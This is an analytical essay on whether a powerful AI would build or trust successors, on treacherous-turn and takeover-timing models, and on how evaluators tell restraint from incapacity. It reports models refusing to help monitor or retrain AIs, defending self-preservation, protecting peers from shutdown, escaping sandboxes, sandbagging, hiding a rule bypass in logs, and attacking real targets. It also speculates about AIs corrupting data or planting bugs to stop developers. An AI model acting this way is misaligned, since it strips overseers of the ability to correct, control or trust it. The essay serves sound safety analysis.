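Forecasts of an AI takeover usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so. The legal scholar Salib (2024) disagrees in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. He argues that the standard reasons for people to fear a more capable AI also apply to an AI that is considering building one.

Suppose an AI that makes paperclips tries to build a better version of itself. The obvious way to pass on its goal is to copy its *objective function*, the formula that scored its behaviour in training. But if that function counts only the clips each AI makes itself, the new AI scores highest by taking the old one's steel.

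The old AI could avoid this rivalry by having a single formula score both systems together. Salib thinks that would fail too, because an AI may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward during training, instead of what the formula rewards. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a game where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a game with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key, including the useless ones, before opening the last chest. Evolution similarly favoured people who left descendants, but people want food and sex for their own sake.

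The paperclip AI may therefore have learned to value bending metal. A successor trained with the same formula might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the old AI would still regard the outcome as a disaster. To pass on its real goal, the old AI would have to find that goal among billions of parameters and write it into another system, which nobody could do when Salib wrote.

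Salib expects this kind of error by default. Many goals earn the same reward as the intended one during training, so an AI will probably learn one of those first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around than abstract ones, and developers discard AIs that cheat to get the reward directly.

Some later research suggests that a model can pass on traits without anyone locating them in its parameters. Scientific American describes a "teacher" model, fine-tuned to like owls, that produced sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. This result weakens the claim that an AI must be able to read its goals before it can copy them, although a liking for owls is much simpler than a full set of goals, and an AI might also pass on traits it would rather lose.

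### Six orders of events

Salib argues that whether an AI would choose to build a successor depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, understanding the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved system.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, risk awareness, alignment | Improves, then pauses when it sees the risk | Moderate |
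| Self-improvement, alignment, risk awareness | Improves without pausing | High |
| Risk awareness, self-improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Risk awareness, alignment, self-improvement | Waits until it can align and build a successor | Low |
| Alignment, risk awareness, self-improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, risk awareness | Improves as soon as it can | High |

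He thinks risk awareness will probably come first, then self-improvement, then alignment. Most people can follow the case for fearing AI, few can improve on the best models, and nobody has solved alignment. Before an AI can deliberately improve itself, it has to know that it has goals and that another system might have different ones. There seem to be far more ways to build a capable AI than to build one with the right goals.

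Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off once AIs reached roughly human ability, at least if the AIs had any influence over it. That would give people a chance to solve alignment before the AIs did.

He also finds some comfort in the orders with a high rating, because they are likely only if alignment is fairly easy, and then people should be able to solve it soon as well. That does not follow if alignment is easier for AIs than for people. Salib found it hard to imagine how a new AI would reliably take on its creator's values, but training the new AI on its creator's output is one possible way.

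No such levelling off had happened by December 2026. GPT-4 could already explain why one AI might fear another, and later models have taken on a growing share of AI research. Being able to explain the danger evidently does not make a model refuse to help with that research. An AI with strong goals of its own and the power to refuse might act differently.

### Whether AIs could hold back together

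Even if every AI wanted to wait, each might build a successor for fear that another would. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this more easily than people can. They might show each other their code, and an AI facing an exact copy of itself could partly predict what the copy would do. There might also be very few of them at first.

He suggests that the situation may be a *stag hunt*, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but nobody wants to cooperate alone. Suppose an AI gets a payoff of 4 if every AI holds back from building a successor, 3 if it alone builds one, 2 if it and another both build, and 0 if it holds back while another builds. Holding back is then the better choice only if the chance that all the others hold back is more than two-thirds. If each of the others is 90 per cent likely to hold back, that chance is 81 per cent in a group of three, 66 per cent in a group of five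 and 53 per cent in a group of seven, so holding back is the better choice only in the group of three.

Sharing code could improve those odds, but only if the AIs could work out each other's goals from it. AIs with that skill would have already solved much of the alignment problem, so they would have less reason to hold back from building a successor.

People might also keep building better AIs. Salib imagines that AIs could stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results that mislead researchers. The AIs would have an extra motive, since people tend to stop running a model once they have a better one.

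### An economic model of the same problem

Gans (2017) had already reached a similar conclusion using an economic model in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. In his model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. An AI that wants paperclips starts with no strength, and it can gain some only by switching on another AI that specialises in gaining power. The power-seeking AI would keep whatever it seized and use it to gain more power. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the other AI on. It can safely use AIs that specialise in research, because they gain no power and have the same reason not to switch on an AI that would.

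Gans asks whether the paperclip AI could instruct the AI it builds to hand over the resources and then stop. He thinks the new AI could never be certain that it had finished its job, so it would carry on.

Salib points out that the model depends on two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve only by creating narrower AIs specialised in power, and that it cannot align those AIs with itself. Gans acknowledges that if a single AI could improve while keeping its original goals, the danger of a takeover would return.

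The model also treats betrayal as certain. Suppose instead that a new power-seeking AI would seize all the world's resources, and might either hand them to its maker or keep them. A maker that values every unit equally would then gain on average only if the chance of loyalty were greater than the share it already holds, just as an attack on rivals must have a chance of success greater than that share. Weaker systems therefore have more reason to gamble on building a dangerous AI, and a dominant AI has more reason to stop them. But if a successor could get ten times as much out of the same resources, a chance of loyalty just above 9 per cent would be enough even for an AI that held 90 per cent of them.

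### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a mathematical version of the problem in 2013. In a simple form, an agent takes an action only after proving the action safe, and it aims to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot check all the successor's actions in advance, because a more capable successor will find actions that the agent cannot. It therefore needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe really is safe.

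Let *S* be the statement that a certain action is safe, and let □*S* mean that the agent's rules of reasoning can prove *S*. The guarantee is then

□*S* → *S*.

By Löb's theorem (1955), rules that can prove □*S* → *S* (if *S* is provable, then *S* is true) can also prove *S*. If the agent could prove the guarantee for every action, it could prove that every action was safe, including the dangerous ones. An agent that reasons soundly therefore cannot prove the guarantee, so it cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) call this the *Löbian obstacle* in *Embedded Agency*. The agent could give its successor weaker rules that it can prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

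An agent that trusts its successors without any proof runs into the *procrastination paradox*. If it has to press a button once, it can put this off every day because it trusts tomorrow's version to do it, and so never press it.

As of 2019, the solutions worked only for limited kinds of agent, such as one that accepts any plan above a set standard rather than seeking the best one. Language models act without first requiring proofs, so the theorem does not stop them from building anything. They could test a successor, as people do, but tests can mislead. Suppose an AI has 1,000 designs for a successor, ten of which share its goals. A test that passes those ten and rejects 99 per cent of the others will also pass about ten bad designs. If the AI picks at random from the designs that passed, it has about an even chance of picking a bad one. A clever successor might also behave well only until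 the tests were over.

A dominant AI cannot avoid the problem of preserving its goals by not building a successor. Demski and Garrabrant point out that keeping its own goals unchanged as it learns is not deeply different from building a successor that shares them.

An AI's restraint might not carry over to its successor either. One proposal for safer AI is a system that picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of a set of ordinary actions instead of searching for the most extreme one. Demski and Garrabrant note that such a system has no special reason to build the same caution into its successor.

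### Improving without a new mind

Readers of Salib's shorter version on the Alignment Forum replied that an AI can become more capable without putting a new mind in charge. It could install faster processors or train narrow AIs to use as tools. It could also run more copies of itself, deleting each after a short task so their goals had little time to diverge. One reader suggested that it could change itself in small steps and restore a backup if anything went wrong.

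Salib agrees that some of these methods are safer, but he expects them to add less capability. He also thinks copies might compete if their goals refer to themselves, and that a very large group of copies might do things that no member intended, as companies and governments do. An AI whose goals had changed would want to keep the new ones, so it would not want to restore a backup. Finnveden and his co-authors propose checks by unchanged copies, which would partly address this problem.

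Even an AI that changes only its tools may influence its later versions in ways it did not plan. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) describes coding agents that received a statement of values, such as openness or conservation, and then repeatedly improved their own work. The values affected what the agents built, and later versions inherited those choices in the code.

These safer methods suit a dominant AI especially well. Salib thought an AI might need to build a chip factory to get better hardware, which would give people a chance to notice and stop it. A system with 90 per cent of the world's compute already has the hardware. If the world's compute kept tripling every year and the system kept its share, it could run nine times as many copies after two years without altering its own model.

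### What changes when no rival is close

Close rivals give an AI a strong reason to build a successor before it knows how to do so safely. When followers are only a few months behind, as they were in December 2026, a leader that stopped for a year would probably be overtaken.

Suppose a successor built today has a 30 per cent chance of having the wrong goals, and another year of work would reduce that to 20 per cent. Suppose also that a successor with the right goals is worth 1 to the AI, and that one with the wrong goals, or displacement by a rival, is worth 0. Building now is then worth 0.7 on average. Waiting a year is worth 0.8 × (1 − *d*), where *d* is the chance that a rival displaces the AI during that year, so waiting is better if *d* is below 12.5 per cent.

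A dominant AI might face a yearly risk of only 0.1 per cent. In that case, it would gain by waiting as long as each extra year of work improved its odds of aligning a successor by at least a tenth of a percentage point. This ignores what the AI loses by going without a successor in the meantime, but an AI facing so little risk could be very patient. It would have no reason to wait forever, since it could build a successor once it had learned to align one.

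The risk stays that low only if nobody else builds something more capable. An AI that considers its own successor a threat has even more reason to worry about one built by others, because it has no influence over that system's goals. So a dominant AI that is reluctant to replace itself may also readily suppress outside successors.

### A successor built by rivals

In both *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's competition scenario, rival AIs hand power to a system they designed together. Each AI agrees to trust a system that an enemy helped build, which is hard to reconcile with Salib's argument that an AI should hesitate to trust even its own successor.

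Fear of war can explain why rivals would build a joint successor. Suppose two equal rivals would each expect 0.4 from a war over a prize worth 1 (an even chance of winning, minus 0.1 for the damage from fighting). A successor that divided the prize equally and enforced the division would give each of them 0.5, and neither would have to rely on the other's promise. If there is a chance *q* that the successor serves neither of them, it is worth 0.5 × (1 − *q*) to each, which is better than war as long as *q* is below 20 per cent.

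A dominant AI has much less reason to accept such a risk, because its neighbours are too weak to threaten it with a damaging war. It could limit their growth and continue as it is. Building a joint successor therefore makes most sense for AIs of nearly equal power, before any of them has become dominant.

Each maker would also worry that the other had hidden something in the design. The more capable maker would be better at both hiding such a flaw and finding one. Their job would be easier if the new system only had to enforce a treaty, because the system might not need to be more capable than its makers. Both examples are fictional, so they are not evidence that such a design would work.

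### How current models treat successors

For now, developers decide when to build a new model, and they increasingly ask existing models to help. Anthropic considers repairing known alignment failures comparatively safe to automate, because public benchmarks can often measure success. People would find it harder to check an AI's work on a successor more capable than both the AI and themselves. It therefore matters whether the models doing this work have preferences about their successors' goals.

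In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) tested whether a model's idea of itself affects how it treats a successor. They fine-tuned five open-weight models to give a particular answer when asked what "I" refers to: the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. Each answer had its own 1,200 training dialogues, none of which expressed a desire or intention.

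The researchers then asked the models to make choices in hypothetical situations. In one, the model has built a far more capable successor and is about to retire. It can train the successor as its own continuation, make it obey the old model ahead of the operator, or make it follow the operator. In another, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down and give its work to an identical system or an unrelated one. The table gives average percentages for the five models.

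| What the model identifies with | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the old model | Successor follows the operator | Accepts an identical replacement | Accepts an unrelated replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models, no fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 96 | 47 | 58 |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 | 74 | 18 |
| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 | 11 | 5 |
| Model family | 48 | 8 | 43 | 74 | 28 |
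| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 | 95 | 52 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 | 84 | 13 |

A model that identifies with its goal loses little when an identical system takes over, and these models accepted such a replacement 95 per cent of the time. But they also made the successor a continuation of themselves almost as often as they left the choice to the operator. A dominant AI that identifies with its goal might easily step aside for a system with the same goal but resist one with a different goal.

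The original models appeared obedient, but when a further question left out the option of following the operator, they chose to keep their own preferences in the successor 98 per cent of the time. The questions were all hypothetical, and no model could act on its answers.

Such answers depend partly on a model's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained small models from scratch and asked them to choose between aligned and misaligned actions. One question, inspired by Agent-4's plans for Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, was whether to give a successor the developers' goals or the model's own. On the set of questions drawn from articles and similar material, models with ordinary training data chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs, equal to about 1 per cent of the training data, cut this to 9 per cent.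 Adding documents about misaligned AIs raised it to 51 per cent. The questions covered many kinds of misbehaviour, so these figures are only indirect evidence about successors.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) ran more realistic tests in a simulated AI company. They asked four models to help monitor or change an AI, which was sometimes the model itself. They found no sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help. The models sometimes defended an AI's self-preservation or objected to taking part in their own training without proper human approval. Fear of replacement does not seem to explain the refusals, because the overall refusal rate did not change when the AI under study was a different model.

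*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of four newer Claude models. The researchers again found no spontaneous sabotage, and the two newest models almost never refused, though all four sometimes left tasks partly unfinished. The researchers also gave the models records of work in which an AI had already begun to sabotage the research. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, while Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI reports that all four models, when asked, could reliably tell the test scenarios from ordinary use, so they may have behaved better than they would in real work.

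Models seem less cooperative when making way for a new system means shutting down another AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports that eight leading models took steps to protect another AI from shutdown without being asked, at rates of up to 99 per cent. Some disabled the shutdown process or tried to copy model weights elsewhere. In one scenario, described in Toback's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026), a fictional company told Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down another AI. The researchers suggested several explanations, including imitation of human sympathy and a general reluctance to harm other agents (Fortune, 2026). If more capable systems shared that reluctance, a dominant AI might build a successor and then struggle to get its own older copies switched off.

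## How to tell whether a powerful system's restraint is choice or incapacity

A powerful system that has never attacked anyone may be unable to attack, afraid of retaliation or unwilling, and outsiders can't tell which from its peaceful record alone. The Claude models that did not sabotage safety research in UK AISI's tests were not capable of taking over the world, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how a dominant AI with that capability would act.

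An AI that holds back only because it is weak or afraid may attack once it is strong. Others need to know why it is holding back while it still has, say, 5 per cent of the world's compute, because they can do little to stop it once it has 90 per cent.

A system may also be restrained for several reasons at once. An AI that is both too weak to attack and deterred by the threat of retaliation will stay peaceful when it first becomes able to attack, and others may mistake this for goodwill.

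### The treacherous turn

Bostrom uses the term *treacherous turn* for an AI that cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book, illustrates the idea with a story. Early self-driving vehicles and military drones kill people by mistake, and the accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the outside world, and it too behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. They let it out, with disastrous results. Every system they had observed became safer as it got smarter, but none of those systems could have gained anything by misbehaving.

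Two new abilities could end an AI's cooperation, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Treacherous Turn*. The AI would no longer need to trade for things once it could take them by force, or to seem friendly to its operators once it could resist shutdown. It might gain one ability long before the other. For example, an AI that had copied itself out of its operators' reach could stop pretending to be friendly to them but still have to trade with everyone else.

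A treacherous turn can begin without deceit. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it does this by giving good advice and earning money, and it has no secret plan for anyone to find. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

He also imagines an AI that accepts being shut down because it expects its makers to build a replacement with similar goals. The AI might even malfunction in a reassuring way, so that they think they have learned something and trust the next system more. So if a dominant AI stepped aside for a successor, that would not prove it was benign.

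One objection is that an AI would probably develop hostile aims before it became good at hiding them, so early versions should reveal those aims. Recent models have misbehaved in ways that their developers noticed. But developers then train away the visible misbehaviour, which may not remove its cause. Paul Christiano argues in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

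### How much a peaceful record proves

Suppose a system is equally likely to be benign, in which case it never attacks, or hostile. A hostile system attacks only if it is able to, with probability *c*, and if it also judges the moment right, with probability *s*. It therefore stays peaceful with probability 1 − *cs*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the system is benign after a period without an attack is

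0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *cs*)) = 1 / (2 − *cs*).

| If the system is hostile | *c* | *s* | Chance it is benign after no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is probably too weak to attack | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| It is strong but expects a better moment later | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| It is strong and gains nothing by waiting | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.87 |

Fear of retaliation also lowers *s*, because a system that expects to be harmed in return will not judge it the right time to attack. Restraint is strong evidence of goodwill only when the system clearly could have attacked and had no reason to wait.

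Later years of peace add less evidence than the first, because a system that is too weak to attack this year will often be too weak next year for the same reason. A century of peace would raise the chance to 93 per cent if the values in the top row applied independently each year, but to 51 per cent at most if there is a 95 per cent probability that a hostile system would be unable to attack throughout the century.

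The starting odds matter too. If only one AI in ten is benign, the conditions in the bottom row raise the chance that the system is benign from 10 per cent to 43 per cent, so it is still more likely to be hostile.

The conditions that make restraint informative also make the test dangerous. With even starting odds, the chance of an attack during the period is 1 per cent in the top row and 43 per cent in the bottom row. Offering a system small temptations is safer, but a patient hostile system has good reason to pass them up.

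### When waiting pays

When a hostile AI would try to seize control depends on what it gains by waiting. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that earns one unit of reward at every step and discounts future reward by a factor of *γ* per step. At each step, people switch it off with probability *p*. It can seize control by accepting a one-time loss of *C* units of reward. The attempt always succeeds, and afterwards nobody can switch it off.

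Cooperating for as long as people allow is worth 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)), while seizing control now is worth *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − *C*. The AI therefore seizes control if

*C* < *γ*/(1 − *γ*) − 1/(1 − *γ*(1 − *p*)).

For a patient AI with a discount factor of *γ* = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown at each step, cooperation is worth 50.25 and control is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is what the AI loses by attacking. It attacks if *C* is below 48.75. With *γ* = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, it attacks only if *C* is below about 3.7. Some AIs may therefore be peaceful only because they care little about the future.

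In this model, an AI attacks only to avoid being shut down. If the patient AI's risk of shutdown fell to 0.1 per cent per step, it would attack only at a cost below 8, and with no risk it would never attack. The model therefore implies that a dominant AI that nobody can switch off would be peaceful, but it leaves out other reasons to attack, such as taking rivals' chips or stopping them from building a successor.

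In Saklakov's model, the AI gains nothing by waiting, because what it would lose by attacking and the risk of shutdown both stay the same. It therefore either attacks at the first step or never does. One step without an attack would then be enough to show that the AI would lose more by attacking than it would gain. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis changes if the AI grows more capable over time, as a real one probably would.

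We can use the same figures to estimate how much growth would matter. Suppose the patient AI would lose 40 by attacking today, so attacking now is worth 59. If it waits ten steps, it gains about 9.2 in the meantime, and discounting and the risk of shutdown reduce the value of everything after that to 82 per cent. If the loss from attacking is still 40 after ten steps, waiting is worth 57.4, so the AI should attack now. If the loss has fallen to 38, waiting is slightly better. If it has fallen to 5, waiting is worth 86.

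A patient AI will wait if it expects even a small gain in strength, so peaceful behaviour is weak evidence while a system is still growing quickly. Restraint is stronger evidence when an AI already has nearly all the world's compute, because it has less to gain from further growth, or when a leader's rivals are catching up, because the leader loses by waiting.

Even when an AI has nothing to gain by waiting, the fact that it stays peaceful shows that the cost *C* is high, but not why. Saklakov represents an aligned AI as one for which seizing control has an enormous cost, because it would violate the AI's own values. But resistance from others can make the cost just as high. Suppose resistance would cost the patient AI 45 and its own reluctance adds 10, for a total of 55, which keeps it peaceful. If it grows strong enough that resistance would cost it only 20, the total falls to 30 and it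 attacks. If its reluctance had been 60, it would have stayed peaceful however strong it became.

Uncertainty about why an AI holds back is also dangerous for the AI. In Saklakov's model, people who think an AI has nothing to lose by attacking will shut it down first. An AI that is unwilling to attack could therefore be shut down because it cannot prove its unwillingness, unless it can bind itself in a way that others can check.

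### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Declassified records show what it could have done and what its officials said about doing it.

Its stockpile was small for most of that time. By official figures it had 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the early bombs were stored in parts, and that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. As late as 1948, only about 30 bombers could carry the bombs, all from one unit in New Mexico. The bombers would have needed airfields abroad to reach most Soviet targets.

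In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. But it did not expect the Soviet government to surrender, and it thought Soviet forces could still advance into western Europe. This is strong evidence that the United States could not have conquered the Soviet Union with atomic bombs alone.

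Some people wanted to use the monopoly more narrowly, to stop anyone else from getting the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic programme of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, favoured forcing a settlement before the Soviet Union had a bomb. A threat might have worked with fewer bombs than a conquest, so a shortage of bombs is a weaker explanation for why the United States made no such threat.

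Some historians give more weight to choice. In *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), Scott Silverstone argues that American leaders held back partly because they and the public thought it wrong to start a war, even against a growing threat. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces a moral aversion to using nuclear weapons, but it was still forming in the late 1940s.

American officials gave both kinds of reason. NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected a surprise attack because it probably would not make the Soviet government give in and because many Americans would find it repugnant. If officials with access to the secret figures had two sufficient reasons, an outsider could hardly have worked out which mattered more.

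The small stockpile was partly a choice. The United States sent most of its soldiers home after 1945, and it could have built bombs and suitable aircraft faster, although trouble with its plutonium reactors slowed production too. A government planning a conquest would probably have tried harder to build the forces it needed. Whether a system tries to overcome its weakness can therefore be better evidence of its intentions than whether it attacks, as long as it cannot hide the effort.

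Timing further weakens the evidence from these years. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953. An aggressive American government would therefore have expected several more years to build up its forces before attacking, so *s* would have been low.

The years after the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, are better evidence about American restraint. In 1950 the United States had 299 bombs and the Soviet Union about five, but the American advantage was clearly temporary. Marc Trachtenberg's article *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) describes how some officials seriously discussed attacking before it disappeared. President Eisenhower told reporters in 1954 that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed a preventive war. A year earlier, though, he had privately raised with his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require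 the United States to start a war at the best moment.

The United States still did not attack, which is better evidence of unwillingness than its restraint in 1947. But by then the Soviet Union could threaten western Europe with its army and a growing number of bombs, so deterrence also explained American restraint better than before.

### Inability and disposition in developers' safety arguments

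AI developers now publish arguments that their models are safe, and these arguments rely on the same explanations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its case in numbered claims. Claim 1, about inability, is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the skills they would need to do harm undetected. Claims 2 to 4, about disposition, are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain situations is low. Claims 5 and 6 are that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned.

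Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is hostile, a 10 per cent chance that a hostile model could act covertly, and a 20 per cent chance that safeguards would then fail. The chance of a catastrophe is 0.04 per cent. If the next model is no more likely to be hostile but has an 80 per cent chance of being able to act covertly, the risk rises eightfold to 0.32 per cent. If its greater skill also raises the chance that safeguards fail to 60 per cent, the risk is almost 1 per cent. As models improve, a developer has to rely more on their disposition.

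This shift has already begun. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed how well an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, could reason without showing its reasoning, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. According to thezvi's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic found in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert capabilities, though not strong enough to overturn Claim 1. The model's greater ability also weakened parts of Claims 3 and 4, but Anthropic thought it had enough other evidence for both. The reviewer agreed for now, but worried that a series of small updates could keep an argument in use after it had stopped being true.

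Part of the evidence for Claim 3 is that earlier Anthropic models did not turn out to be severely misaligned, which resembles the reasoning in Bostrom's story. The report also uses evidence from how Anthropic trained the models and how they behaved in alignment tests, and it acknowledges that abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow.

The misbehaviour Anthropic has found so far does not look like a bid for power. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic was fairly confident Mythos Preview broke rules to finish tasks users had set, not to pursue a hidden goal. That is reassuring about the model's present intentions, but less so about what would happen if it became much more powerful, since the AI in Bostrom's story about the sponsor had no hidden goal either.

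An AI might also pretend to be incapable. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes Anthropic's concern that models could *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform, in tests of dangerous abilities. A misaligned model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. If a model is sandbagging, its low score is not evidence of inability.

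In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Outsiders have had limited means to check such judgements. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an assessment of the August argument for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

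### Models that suspect a test

A developer can test more safely whether a model is unwilling to misbehave by staging an opportunity that looks real. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios. Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave it tasks, most of which it could complete only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5.

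Incapacity probably doesn't explain the decline, because Mythos 5.2 is better at hacking than the models that escaped more often. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. But Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The model may have become better behaved, better at recognising tests, or both.

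The UK's AI Security Institute found even more suspicion in its own tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. If a hostile model held back whenever it had that thought, it could reveal itself in only 4 per cent of cases. One clean result would then raise the probability that a model is benign from 50 per cent to only 51 per cent. This calculation is pessimistic, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still misbehave.

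Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that this suspicion can make misbehaviour look either rarer or more common than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly similar real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

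The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain the difference. They succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test measured respect for warnings, but only 23 per cent when they guessed that it measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. These models were trying to give the right answer and sometimes misjudged what it was. A hostile model trying to pass would have more reason to guess correctly.

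A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

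A model's account of its own motives does not reliably predict what it will do. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects it is being tested, because a hostile model would also have reason to behave well.

### What interpretability can add

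Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity. In principle, it could detect hostile goals in an AI that is still too weak to act on them, so nobody would have to test the AI by giving it a dangerous opportunity. Suppose a method flags 90 per cent of hostile systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of benign ones. If a system starts with even odds of being benign and the method does not flag it, the chance that it is benign rises to 90 per cent. Watching the same system do nothing while it was too weak to attack raised the chance only to 51 per cent.

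No existing method is known to be that accurate at finding hostile goals, but some can already distinguish a deliberate act from an innocent one. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic told a Mythos 5 agent not to use the internet. The agent tried anyway and described one attempt in its log as a harmless connection check, but its internal activity indicated that it was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

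Interpretability can also reveal when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. Anthropic used it to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 had this suspicion and let it affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic said little about how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

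Researchers could estimate how much a system's good behaviour depends on recognising a test by suppressing the internal activity linked to suspicion and running the test again. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misaligned behaviour became somewhat more common. The method cannot reproduce real use exactly, because suppressing one pattern may disturb others.

Any such method is hard to validate. Researchers can try it on models they deliberately trained to be hostile, but a model that became hostile by accident might represent its goals differently. If developers train a model until the warning signs disappear, they may teach it to hide the signs without changing its goals. A search for secret plans would also have found nothing in Bostrom's sponsor-pleasing AI, which had no such plan until it thought of the electrodes. Researchers would have had to understand its goal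 well enough to predict what it would do with more power.

Meanwhile, other ways of overseeing AI are getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help overseers catch misbehaving models are declining, some faster than the researchers had expected.

Inspection also requires access. A developer can examine its own models, but rivals and foreign governments usually cannot, and they may have the most to fear from a dominant AI. Like other safeguards, a right to inspect the AI would be easiest to secure before it became dominant. Even if inspectors had that right, the AI might show them a harmless copy instead of the system in use.
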